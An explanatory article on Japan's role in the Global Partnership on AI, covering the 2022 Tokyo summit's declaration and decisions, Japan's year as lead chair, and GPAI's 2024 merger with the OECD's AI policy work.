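# Japan's chairing of the Global Partnership on AI, the 2022 Tokyo summit and the Tokyo Centre

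## What is the Global Partnership on AI, and how did Japan come to chair it?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of governments that runs joint projects on the responsible development and use of AI, with experts from research, industry, civil society and trade unions. Japan was one of its 15 founding members in June 2020. It hosted the third annual summit in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November 2022 and chaired the group from then until December 2023. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body in which mostly wealthy democracies coordinate economic policy. GPAI now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

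GPAI's founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI", according to their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The theory was mainly the OECD AI Principles, a 2019 recommendation that the OECD calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The first half says that those who build or run AI systems should pursue benefits for people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, disclose enough for people to understand and challenge the systems' decisions, keep the systems robust, secure and safe, and be accountable for how they work. The second half asks governments to invest in research, support data sharing and digital infrastructure, adapt their regulation, prepare workers for a changing labour market and cooperate across borders. Countries that want to join GPAI must endorse these principles,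 whether or not they belong to the OECD.

Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), GPAI works on applying the principles and does not develop high-level norms or policy of its own. It does not work on national defence, and membership creates no legally binding obligations.

### From Takamatsu to the launch

The discussions that led to GPAI began in the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's ministers for information and communication technology in Takamatsu, their first meeting in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, proposed eight basic principles for AI development at the meeting. The Japan Times (2016) reported that these included human control over AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy.

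Accounts differ slightly on how much the other ministers agreed to. In the slides *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), Yukiko Tsuchiya, an official of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), recorded that they agreed to Takaichi's proposal that the G7 lead international discussions with a view to non-binding guidelines. In The Japan Times, Takaichi claimed only general support for further discussion. On both accounts, the ministers agreed to continue discussions but did not commit to the eight principles. In closing remarks recorded in MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi said the G7 should develop principles together with the OECD and other international organisations.

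MIC continued this work through an advisory group, set up in 2016, which produced draft guidelines for AI developers by July 2017. The draft now had nine principles and was explicitly "soft law", meaning that courts could not enforce it. That September the G7 ministers, meeting in Turin, declared a shared vision of "human-centric" AI and credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. A month later, as Tsuchiya also recorded, MIC and the OECD held a conference on AI policy in Paris. By then Japan had brought AI to the G7 as a topic and given the group a preference for voluntary rules, but it had not created an institution to carry out the work.

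On 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit at Charlevoix, Canada and France called for an international study group on AI in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). In December they published a mandate for an "International Panel on AI", which would write reports and assessments at its members' request, according to the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website. A declaration of values followed in May 2019, along with a plan for a steering committee, a secretariat, thematic working groups and an annual plenary of experts. GPAI later took over most of these arrangements. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

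The United States was missing from that list. According to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020), White House officials feared that the group would harm American technology companies, even though it could not regulate them. G7 leaders still acknowledged the project, under its new name, at Biarritz in August 2019. In October, President Emmanuel Macron announced that centres in Paris and Montreal and a secretariat at the OECD would support it. The US government changed its position in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology", in a story that The Public's Radio ran as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*.

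The Global Partnership on AI launched on 15 June 2020, after the last G7 holdout agreed to join. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

French and Japanese accounts of GPAI's origins begin at different points. The French announcement, which survives as the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, presents the launch as the culmination of two years' work by French and Canadian diplomats. The timeline in *GPAI東京専門家支援センターの活動について* (2024), slides by NICT, the Japanese research institute that now houses GPAI's Tokyo Centre, begins with Takamatsu in 2016. The accounts are compatible, since NICT also credits Canada and France with initiating GPAI, and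 Japan's contribution was to put AI principles on the G7's agenda in the first place.

### How GPAI worked in 2022

By January 2022 GPAI had grown to 25 members, and four more joined at the Tokyo summit that November. Ministers at the summit also revised the Terms of Reference. The description here follows the revised text except where it differs from earlier practice.

The GPAI Council, on which every member had a seat, held ultimate authority and met in two formats. Ministers or their deputies met once a year as the Ministerial Council, which admitted new members, approved the themes for the experts' work and decided whether to establish new support centres. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council, which appointed experts, approved projects and set the budget. The Council voted only if a member objected to a proposal, and most decisions then needed a two-thirds majority.

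The experts together formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group. It had 100 to 150 members, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). Governments nominated some of them and others put themselves forward, but all served as individuals and spoke for neither their country nor their employer. They worked in four groups:

- Responsible AI, which from March 2022 also took in the experts of an earlier subgroup on pandemic response
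- Data Governance
- Future of Work
- Innovation and Commercialisation

A Steering Committee linked the governments to the experts. It had five government and six non-government representatives until the Tokyo revision added a sixth government seat for an emerging or developing country.

A working group proposed each project, the Steering Committee put it into an annual work plan, and the Executive Council approved the plan. At least three experts then led the project, and all of them had to approve the result before it went to the full experts' group for review and then to the Council. Each publication carried a notice of whose views it represented, because a report by GPAI's experts did not commit GPAI's governments or the OECD.

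The Japanese research firm InfoCom Research (情報通信総合研究所) lists a fairly varied set of practical results for 2022 in *GPAI（Global Partnership on AI）関連調査 最終報告書* (2023), a survey it wrote for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The Future of Work group published ten principles for fair work with AI. Another project gave electricity companies a form for scoring their own readiness for AI from one to five in areas such as data, staff skills and governance.

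The secretariat at the OECD in Paris supported the Council and the Steering Committee, while separate centres supported the experts. The Montreal centre supported the groups on Responsible AI and Data Governance, and a Paris centre under Inria, the French computer science institute, supported the other two. Japan opened a third centre only in July 2024.

The costs fell unevenly. All members were expected to help pay for the secretariat, in principle in equal shares, though contributions were formally voluntary. The support centres got none of this money and relied mainly on funding from their host countries. The Canadian government promised the Montreal centre up to C$10 million over five years and Quebec promised C$5 million, according to BetaKit's *Canadian, Quebec governments pledge $15 million to create AI centre in Montréal*. The basic budget for projects had also come from France and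 Canada, Alan Paic, the head of the secretariat, said at the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023). Partners added contributions in kind. The experts worked about six to eight hours a month unpaid and had to cover their own travel unless their government or employer did.

So two of the 25 members paid most of the standing cost of the projects GPAI existed to carry out. That was a weak financial basis for a group that kept admitting members, and the revised terms allowed for a common fund to which every government could contribute.

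### How the chair rotated

Three members led the Council at any time. Each served a year as Incoming Support Chair, then a year as Lead Chair, then a year as Outgoing Support Chair. Members elected a new incoming chair each year by simple majority. The Lead Chair ran the Council's meetings, spoke for the members in public and hosted the annual summit. The incoming chair proposed the themes for the following year.

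| Start of term | Incoming chair | Lead Chair | Outgoing chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, November 2021 | Japan | France | Canada |
| Tokyo summit, November 2022 | India | Japan | France |

Most international groups hold their main meeting during or near the end of a presidency. In GPAI, the Lead Chair hosted the summit on the first day of its term, as Yoichi Iida of MIC told the Internet Governance Forum. Canada's minister also handed the chair to France at the opening ceremony of the Paris summit, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). The host therefore prepared its summit while another country held the chair, and used it to announce plans. Japan could set out its intentions in Tokyo, but ministers could not assess its year as chair until the next summit, in New Delhi in December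 2023.

GPAI's members chose Japan as chair a year in advance, at the Ministerial Council of November 2021. *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022), a short set of slides on the summit from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), describes the decision. METI calls Japan the chair for 2022, while GPAI's ministers called it the Lead Chair for 2023, but both mean the same term, which began in late November 2022.

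### Why Japan took part

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) joined GPAI together in 2020 and jointly organised the Tokyo summit. MIC's first stated reason for joining was continuity with Japan's earlier diplomacy. In *Establishment of GPAI and Participation* (2020), it described membership as a way to help put into practice the G20 AI Principles, which ministers of the G20, a wider group of large economies, had agreed in Ibaraki-Tsukuba, Japan. By October 2022 its language was more political. In *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022), MIC wrote of promoting democratic values and public trust through GPAI, and noted that the summit would be the first in Asia.

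METI also had a commercial concern. InfoCom Research argued at the start of its survey for the ministry that discussions in international AI meetings can create de facto standards, which would probably affect Japanese companies. It singled out GPAI because the group's reports had grown in number and quality by its third year. GPAI's terms of reference rule out norm-setting, but a model contract or a self-assessment form can become standard practice without any government adopting it as a rule, and a country whose experts help to write it has some say over what companies will later face. Fourteen Japanese experts were taking part in GPAI by then.

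While other countries were considering binding laws, InfoCom Research also advised in the survey that Japan link its work in GPAI to standards and to soft law that would not hold back innovation. MIC had pressed for a similar approach in 2016.

These documents explain why Japan joined and followed GPAI's work, but they are weaker evidence of why it wanted the chair. The survey dates from March 2023, well after Japan was chosen, and any host government would write press releases like MIC's. Still, wanting the chair is consistent with Japan's reasons for joining, since a Lead Chair had more influence over the themes and the public message than an ordinary member.

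### Did India take the chair in Tokyo?

Indian reports from November 2022 give a different account of who took over as chair. On 22 November, LatestLY ran a story in which the news agency ANI, citing India's electronics and IT ministry, reported that India "assumed the Chair" at the Tokyo summit. Outlook Business published an earlier official statement, which described a "symbolic takeover from France", under the headline *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23*.

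India won the election for incoming chair with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes, according to ETV Bharat. That article and the Outlook Business article both list Japan as Lead Council Chair and India as Incoming Council Chair, which contradicts the headline. The three-chair system probably caused the confusion, since India did become one of the Council's three chairs that week. Japan replaced France as lead chair, France became outgoing chair, and India took the incoming seat that Japan had left.

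In the Tokyo declaration (GPAI, 2022), GPAI's ministers named Japan as Lead Chair for 2023 and welcomed India's election as incoming chair. The *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (GPAI, 2023), which they approved in New Delhi a year later, again named Japan as the 2023 Lead Chair and named India as Lead Chair for 2024.

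## What did the Tokyo summit decide in November 2022?

GPAI's ministers took their main decisions in Tokyo in a single two-and-a-half-hour session on the morning of 22 November 2022. They adopted a declaration, revised the group's terms of reference, admitted four countries, added a fourth priority theme, and approved a work plan and a budget for 2023. Most of these decisions concerned how GPAI itself would run, and the few new duties the ministers took on were not enforceable.

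### The two days

The summit was a hybrid event at the Hotel Chinzanso Tokyo, as METI had announced in *GPAI Summit 2022 to be Held in Japan* (2022). The Japanese organisers counted about 300 people at the hotel and about 300 more online. Delegations from all of GPAI's members at the time, 24 countries and the EU, took part.

Monday began with half an hour of speeches. The experts then met for two hours and the Executive Council for an hour and a half, before a ministerial dialogue and a dinner. The Ministerial Council met on Tuesday morning and the Steering Committee in the afternoon. Alongside these meetings, the four working groups held public sessions and there were 21 side events.

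Canada and Slovenia took part at cabinet level. France, India, Brazil, Singapore and Czechia were among the countries represented by a responsible minister or vice-minister, in some cases by video. Japan's representatives were more junior. Ayano Kunimitsu, a parliamentary vice-minister at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), chaired the Ministerial Council, and State Minister Yoshifumi Tsuge spoke for the ministry at the opening, according to MIC's *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022). Both posts rank below the minister, and Kunimitsu's was the lower. That may mean the summit was not a high political priority for the Japanese government, though the chair's rank is weak evidence either way.

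Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, urged members by video to consider a common framework of rules on data governance, safety and trust, according to BusinessWorld's *MoS Chandrasekhar Calls for Common Framework of Rules and Guidelines*. Ministers did not adopt such a framework.

### The Ministers' Declaration

The declaration was the first that ministers had adopted at a GPAI summit, and the organisers credited it to Japan's initiative. The first of its 13 short clauses only names the meeting, and the verbs in the other 12 show how much ministers were willing to commit to.

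| What ministers did | Clauses | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or confirmed a commitment | 2, 3, 6, 9, 10 | OECD AI Principles; human-centred values and democracy; work with the experts; cooperation with the OECD and UNESCO; cooperation between public and private bodies |
| Opposed something | 4 | Unlawful and irresponsible use of AI |
| Welcomed, noted, encouraged, invited or supported | 5, 7, 8, 11, 12, 13 | France's year as chair; revised terms and funding; the experts' output; the 2023 projects; outreach to other countries and forums; India's election and Japan's plans |

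Even the five commitments include no deadline, funding amount or specific task. One commits members to the OECD AI Principles, which every member had already accepted on joining.

In clause 4, GPAI's ministers opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use of artificial intelligence and other technologies" that conflicts with their shared values. They named no country, company or practice, and did not define "irresponsible". Joanna Shields, who chaired the experts, wrote of heightened tensions between nations in her foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which the experts presented at the summit. The clause may reflect the same concern, but it is broad enough to cover almost any misuse of technology.

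In clause 7, ministers welcomed "further engagement from Members" in funding GPAI, including its secretariat and a proposed pooled fund for projects. The members were the ministers' own governments, but the text contains no pledges from any of them.

In Clause 9, ministers committed to closer cooperation with the OECD, a permanent observer at GPAI, and UNESCO, an observer. Both organisations had their own recommendations on AI. Ministers also noted that the OECD had set up a Working Party on AI Governance, which they described as complementing GPAI's project-based approach.

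Soon after the summit, Yoichi Iida of MIC and Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud, then head of GPAI's secretariat, presented the partnership at the Internet Governance Forum, where the question came up of whether its work overlapped with the OECD's. According to the session report, IGF (2022), GPAI's role was to run applied projects while the OECD discussed policy and governance frameworks, and governments would settle binding rules elsewhere.

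### The revised terms and the pooled fund

Ministers gave two purposes for revising the terms of reference: more dialogue between governments and experts, and a route to common funding for projects.

The experts made a stronger connection with member governments their overriding priority for 2023. Under the revised terms, working groups submit drafts or progress reports to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment, and hold workshops on current projects for interested governments. Governments can therefore comment before a report is finished, though the experts keep sole responsibility for its content.

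The revised terms allowed any member to contribute to a common pool of seed funding, which the secretariat would administer under a rolling three-year budget. Contributions were voluntary, and the terms set no amount. The Executive Council first had to write procedures for running the pool, a condition repeated in nearly every provision on the fund. The ministers therefore authorised the fund in Tokyo but left the work of creating it to Japan's year as chair.

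Governments and outside contributors could still support individual projects through the centres in Montreal and Paris. The centre had to notify the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance of any significant contribution, and one member's objection was enough to stop the collaboration, whereas GPAI decisions usually needed only a two-thirds majority.

### Four new members and a fourth theme

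GPAI admitted Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye, growing from 25 members to 29. The Ministerial Council approved Türkiye's application unanimously, according to the Turkish foreign ministry, which the news agency Report cited in *Turkiye becomes member of GPAI* (2022). Senegal became the group's first African member. Shields had argued in her foreword that GPAI needed more members from the Global South if it wanted to lead the international debate on AI, and admitting Senegal and Argentina began to address this. The revised terms cap the number of experts at six per member, so the four additions raised the limit to 174.

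The ministers approved a fourth priority theme for GPAI, the use of AI for a resilient society, which Japan had proposed as incoming chair. The three existing themes were climate change, health and life sciences (including pandemics), and the effects of AI on human rights.

In the declaration, ministers supported Japan's intention to promote a resilient society "through AI deployment and empowerment of citizens". They did not define such a society, and the wording is vague enough to cover most uses of AI that a government might favour. MIC used slightly stronger wording in its press release, writing that members "welcome the promotion of" such a society. One side event covered disaster response under the same heading, which gives a better idea of what Japan had in mind.

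The theme also came late in the preparation of the 2023 work plan. The experts had begun collecting project ideas in January 2022, and their report to the summit still mentioned only the three older priorities. They wrote that they would continue nine projects and start eight, though their list contains 18 projects. The new ones included work on gender equality in AI, on governments supplying data to AI developers, and on explaining the decisions of AI systems used in education. None was specifically about disasters, although several dealt with climate change.

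The organisers listed the work plan and the budget among the Ministerial Council's decisions. Under the terms of reference, the Executive Council was responsible for both, and it had met the afternoon before, so the ministers were probably confirming what officials had already decided.

### What the experts presented

The most ambitious project examined whether social media recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees next, draw people towards terrorist and violent extremist content. Outside researchers can survey users, track their browsing or set up simulated accounts, but InfoCom Research explained in its summary of the project that all these methods have serious weaknesses. Companies can learn more from their own tests, in which they already compare versions of a recommender on different groups of users.

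The experts therefore proposed studies in three stages. Company engineers and outside researchers would first agree on a design. The engineers would then run the study while the researchers monitored it, and finally the results would be published in a paper. Twitter had informally proposed a study of this kind, and the experts had discussed the idea with several governments, including Japan's. By the time of the summit they had won support for pilot projects in international forums on extremist content, but a full study with a company remained to be done in 2023.

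A second project had already produced a usable web portal for small firms, which often do not know whether AI would help them or whom to buy it from. The Innovation and Commercialisation group built it with technical help from AI Singapore, a national programme. A firm fills in a questionnaire that places it on a four-step scale from "AI unaware" to "AI competent", and can then look through examples and search for suppliers that have passed a similar assessment. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested the portal, and their feedback led to 14 suggested improvements, such as not asking firms for the same company details repeatedly.

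The Future of Work group sent students into workplaces to find out how organisations used AI. Over three years, students and experts collected 140 cases in more than 15 countries. The Japanese team's 2022 survey covered 45 cases in 19 industries. The team classed 20 of the systems as "digital coworkers", which work alongside staff, and 10 as substitutes for people. These descriptions are useful, but they cannot show how common either kind of system is because the cases were volunteered.

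The data governance experts studied data trusts, bodies that manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. They looked at how these might serve cyclists in London, small farmers in India and people displaced by climate change in Peru. As a next step, they were doing fieldwork around Lake Chad, consulting refugees and the organisations that support them.

The experts drew 12 recommendations to governments from this work. The first was to choose projects from the 2023 work plan and help carry them out. Ten of the 12 only asked governments to "consider" something. One firmer recommendation called for "grand challenges", prize contests for responsible AI projects, with funding that could range from about 250,000 to several million in an unstated currency. The other called for tools to measure how AI affects progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

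The experts suggested that members consider the merits of "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines". This left the main disagreement among members unresolved, since the EU was drafting a binding law while Japan preferred voluntary guidance. Ministers "took note" of the experts' recommendations on trends and topics, which did not commit them to any action.

### The side events

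GPAI's experts and centres ran 12 of the side events, and Japanese companies, ministries and research bodies ran the other nine. In the session on disasters, staff from the technology company Fujitsu described systems that predict disasters in real time from observation data and assess damage from satellite images. They also said that predictions are uncertain and that developers often lack the data to train a system because serious disasters are rare.

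The research institute NICT held a session on machine translation. The speakers discussed the state of the technology and what role second-language teaching would have as machine translation improved. Another Japanese session featured a start-up developing real-time braille translation.

At a University of Tokyo session on the future of work, three people who work in a café through remote-controlled OriHime robots joined the panel. The robots were also at the ministers' dinner, where guests talked with the disabled people operating them from elsewhere. This was probably the clearest example of what Japan meant by empowering citizens.

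METI and the World Economic Forum's Japanese centre organised a more technical comparison of AI governance in Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom. METI presented its non-binding guidelines for companies, and Singapore presented its testing toolkit, AI Verify. Companies from Japan and Singapore described their ethics principles and risk reviews, but said they struggled with the cost of governance and with deciding which risks to tackle first.

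### Eight days before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight days after the summit closed. The ministers' declaration contains nothing on generative AI, the kind of system that produces text, images or code on request.

GPAI's experts had foreseen more of the next year's policy debate, though they gave it only about a paragraph in a report of some 50 pages. They listed "Foundational Models", large general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT, among three areas of emerging technology to explore. They described large language models as impressive but opaque and hard to control, and warned of misinformation campaigns and fraud. They also noted that companies did most of the research because it required so much computing power, and that the models raised unsettled questions of liability and intellectual property.

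On 13 October, Japanese GPAI experts held a round table on image generators, according to InfoCom Research. One suggestion was a system for checking whether a person or an AI had made a work, even where the law did not require such a check. At the summit, Osamu Sudo, a Japanese GPAI expert, discussed foundation models in a side event on AI governance.

None of this was on the project list yet. The experts argued that such models called for faster and more flexible governance than ordinary legislation. As a first response, they presented a new project on regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out a technology under official supervision. The sandbox they planned for 2023 was for public procurement.

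## What did Japan do as chair, and how did GPAI come to merge with the OECD's AI work?

Japan's stated aims as Lead Chair were modest, and GPAI's experts soon turned much of their attention to generative AI. Meanwhile, the members failed to agree on new terms for hosting GPAI's secretariat. They kept looking for a solution under India's chairmanship, which led to the merger.

### Japan's three aims

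In October 2023, Yoichi Iida of MIC told the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto that Japan, as chair, had concentrated on getting GPAI to deliver a clearer message to the rest of the world, working on AI for a resilient society, and giving the experts more chances to present their views. His examples were the ministers' first declaration, the adoption of the theme and the side events, all from the Tokyo summit. That summit opened Japan's term, so the rest of the year is a better test of these aims.

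GPAI kept issuing declarations after the Tokyo summit, and the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists two from New Delhi and one from Belgrade. These do not show that its message reached more people, and in December 2023 GPAI's ministers were still promising more work to make its results visible.

The resilient-society theme had less effect, and in 2023 it was mostly a new label for existing work. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) lists nine projects under it. Four were already running, including one to help small firms adopt AI and another on standard contract terms for sharing data and AI models. The other five were proposals for 2024, such as teaching factory workers about AI and studying how generative AI might change doctors' work. The experts mentioned disaster response when describing the theme, but none of the nine titles refers to disasters.

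Japan's third aim, more room for the experts, had the clearest results, although the main initiatives came from others.

### The town hall and the Montreal workshop

After the release of ChatGPT, US representatives in GPAI asked the experts for a quick analysis of generative AI. In January 2023, Inma Martinez, the new chair of the experts' group, proposed a "town hall", which the experts held on 15 May. They briefed the governments and then took questions about copyright, liability and how to tell AI-generated content from human work. Some delegates wondered whether large language models needed broader rules because people use them for so many purposes. The experts recommended giving scientists and developers more resources to build AI, as a complement to commercial development.

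On 25 and 26 September, government delegates and experts met in Montreal to design projects together. The support centres in Montreal and Paris organised this "innovation workshop", which the Montreal centre, CEIMIA, had proposed in earlier years. The organisers cancelled a session on climate change because too few people were interested, so both remaining sessions dealt mainly with generative AI. The teams proposed 44 initiatives.

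The experts counted 80 participants from 18 countries, while CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) gives nearly 110, including 59 government representatives and 19 GPAI experts. Those two groups add up to 78, close to 80, so the lower count probably leaves out guests and staff.

Japan chaired the Executive Council and co-chaired the Steering Committee during these months, and could have obstructed either event. But according to the experts' report, the town hall originated with the American request and the workshop with CEIMIA. Ministers later credited Japan's leadership with strengthening GPAI as an inclusive initiative, without naming a particular action.

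### The missing project fund

Five of the workshop's ideas went into the 2024 work plan, including coordinating access to computing power and auditing whether AI developers follow safety codes of conduct. None had secure funding. The annual project budget would not cover them, so the experts invited governments to "adopt" the projects.

The pooled fund that ministers had authorised in Tokyo was meant to spread this cost. In October 2023 Alan Paic of the secretariat described it as still to come. A month later the experts named only Canada and France as providers of the basic project budget. The December declaration contains a commitment to adopt projects but no mention of a pool, and the 2024 merger plan does not include one either. Opening the fund was the most concrete task the Tokyo summit had left for the year, and it very probably did not happen during Japan's term.

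### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2023. G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May and agreed to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which later produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The leaders wanted GPAI to contribute practical projects.

In a statement on 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) told their ministers to work with GPAI and the OECD to complete a broader policy framework, including "project based cooperation", by the end of the year. That gave GPAI a recognised supporting role, but the G7 governments kept control of the process.

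GPAI's experts compared their work with ten concerns on the G7's list and counted 18 "solutions" in their pipeline, including projects that had not started. One of the more specific ideas was that any company releasing a foundation model should also provide a way to detect text the model generated. Martinez told the Internet Governance Forum that the idea had reached the European Parliament and the US Congress.

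Japan's position in both GPAI and the G7 is a more likely explanation for the G7's request than the town hall, which the experts' report credits. The G7 leaders met only four days after the town hall, so officials had probably planned GPAI's role already. Iida was responsible at MIC for digital policy in GPAI, the G7 and the OECD, and told the forum that Japan wanted stronger links between GPAI and other international work.

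### From hosting talks to merger

The merger grew out of an administrative problem. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France, which was due to end in December 2023. Members negotiated a new memorandum during 2023, but the talks failed, according to a GPAI (2024) concept note on the partnership's future, which gives no reason. Members then supported a six-month extension, until 30 June 2024.

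The ministers' declaration of 13 December 2023 shows little sign of this trouble. In New Delhi, the ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and to avoid duplicating the work of other bodies, including the OECD. They also addressed generative AI, which the Tokyo declaration had not covered, and made sustainable agriculture a new priority theme. For 2024, they supported India's plan to promote fairer access to computing power, data and other resources for AI research.

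At the same summit, both of GPAI's councils welcomed a proposal from "the Chair" for a small working group on GPAI's future structure. Eighteen of the 29 members initially joined it. The group met five times between January and May 2024 and put two options to the Executive Council:

- keep GPAI's governance as it was, with a secretariat outside the OECD
- create a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name

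The Executive Council chose the joint partnership on 7 March. The concept note lists lower costs and less duplication as advantages of the merger, but does not record the arguments on each side. A secretariat outside the OECD would have needed a new host and reliable funding, and members had just failed to agree on terms with the existing host.

Working out the details took until the last week of the extension. The Executive Council approved a draft on 4 June, on condition that it clarify the role of the support centres. One member, unnamed in the note, then asked for clearer language on equal treatment and control of the budget. The Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. Members normally had two weeks to object to a written decision, but GPAI's terms of reference allowed the Lead Chair to shorten the period.

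Ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July. In the summit's declaration, GPAI (2024) announced the "integrated partnership" with the OECD.

### What part did Japan play in the merger?

Japan was Lead Chair when the hosting talks failed and presumably had a leading role in them. The public documents do not record what Japan proposed, and they do not attribute the failure to it or any other member.

Japan still had a seat on GPAI's Steering Committee in 2024 as outgoing chair, and it also sat on the bureau that led the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. The merger plan combined the countries on these two bodies into the new partnership's first Steering Group. Only Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to both bodies. Japan's Vice-Minister Hiroshi Yoshida also addressed GPAI's ministerial meeting on 3 July, according to the Indian Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the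 GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024).

None of this shows which option Japan preferred. The concept note does not name the working group's 18 members, so even Japan's membership is unconfirmed.

It is also unclear whether "the Chair" who proposed the group was Japan or India, because the chair changed hands at that summit. Iida had said that a new Lead Chair takes over on the first day. The summit opened on 12 December, and the Executive Council met that evening, according to GPAI's agenda (2023). If the handover happened as Iida described, India was already chair when the councils welcomed the proposal. But the declaration approved the next day still calls India the incoming chair.

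Indian press reports are weak evidence that the proposal was India's. The Deccan Herald (2023) reported after the summit that a "smaller grouping" of members would meet over the next few months, although it said they would discuss principles for regulating AI, not GPAI's structure. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid to make* (2024) credits India's IT ministry with six months of intense negotiations on bringing OECD countries into GPAI. The article cites government insiders and presents GPAI as a future global regulator, but the merger did not give it that role. India is the more likely author of the proposal, but the evidence is inconclusive.

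### What the merger changed

| | Before July 2024 | Under the merger plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Ministerial Council, once a year | Council, normally once a year |
| Officials | Executive Council, three times a year | Plenary, at least twice a year |
| Preparation between meetings | Steering Committee of governments and experts | Steering Group, about once a month, with no power to decide |
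| Decisions | Usually a two-thirds vote if a member objected | Consensus |
| Experts | GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group, separate from the OECD's network | One expert community |
| Paying for the secretariat | EUR 54,000 a year from each member | OECD core budget, plus EUR 20,000 a year from each member outside the OECD |

The Plenary is the main working body. It approves the work programme, publications and new members, and chooses its own chair or co-chairs each year. The Council gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions. Business, civil society, trade unions and the support centres can speak in the Plenary but do not take part in its decisions.

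"Equal footing" means that countries outside the OECD have the same rights in the partnership as OECD members. The plan also provided for citizens of non-OECD countries to become eligible for jobs in the secretariat. But although the partnership approves its own budget, that budget then forms part of the OECD's overall budget, which only OECD members adopt.

The new fee was 63% lower than the old contribution. In July 2024, only six GPAI member countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Their fees would total EUR 120,000 a year, so OECD members would pay for nearly all of the secretariat.

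The OECD (2024) put the initial membership at 44 countries. Sixteen were OECD members that had not belonged to GPAI, and 13 of those were European. The share of members from outside the OECD therefore fell at first, from 6 of 28 to 6 of 44, although Firstpost had described the expansion as a way to reduce Europe's dominance and bring in more of the Global South.

The need for consensus also limited what the group could declare. In New Delhi in July 2024, ministers reaffirmed their commitment to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. At the enlarged group's first Council meeting, in Belgrade that December, a delegation suggested mentioning the recommendation again. The chair left it out of the declaration because members did not all agree, according to the meeting record (GPAI, 2024).

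### Criticisms of GPAI, and the worry about independence

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) identifies three weaknesses in GPAI before the merger: its organisational structure, its unstable budget and its lack of a clear, well-communicated mission. It predicts that the merger will address them, but this prediction is better supported for some of the weaknesses than for others.

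GPAI's defenders had long responded to claims that it duplicated the OECD's work by pointing to its focus on projects. The OECD was also invited to every GPAI expert working group to avoid duplication. But the two still had separate expert networks, and the merger plan describes their secretariats as overlapping, so combining them was a fairly direct solution.

Low visibility is harder to fix. Iida had called GPAI's messaging a weakness, and the December 2023 declaration suggests that ministers still saw a problem a year later. Approved reports now carry both logos and appear on a GPAI page that the OECD hosts. This probably widens their audience, but it may also make GPAI harder to distinguish from the OECD.

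The merger gave the secretariat a dependable budget, but the support centres still rely on their own governments for funding, so the practical projects remain vulnerable to a few countries' decisions.

The merger also raised the worry that GPAI would lose its independence, only months after ministers had promised to strengthen it. Members therefore made keeping GPAI's identity a condition of the plan. They kept the name, a separate ministerial Council and an equal say for every member.

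These safeguards protect the influence of GPAI's member governments more than the freedom of its experts. Under the old rules, the experts had sole responsibility for their reports, but the Plenary must now approve a report before it can appear under the GPAI name. Experts can still run projects outside the official programme under a related brand, but governments first get three weeks to comment, and the partnership's budget does not cover the work.

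### GPAI in 2026

GPAI now has 46 member countries, plus the EU. Its Council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, neither of which belongs to the OECD, as new members in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Membership has grown slowly and remains below the 65 countries that India had hoped for, according to Firstpost. The OECD's published conditions require new members to show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so its admission suggests that members interpret this condition broadly.

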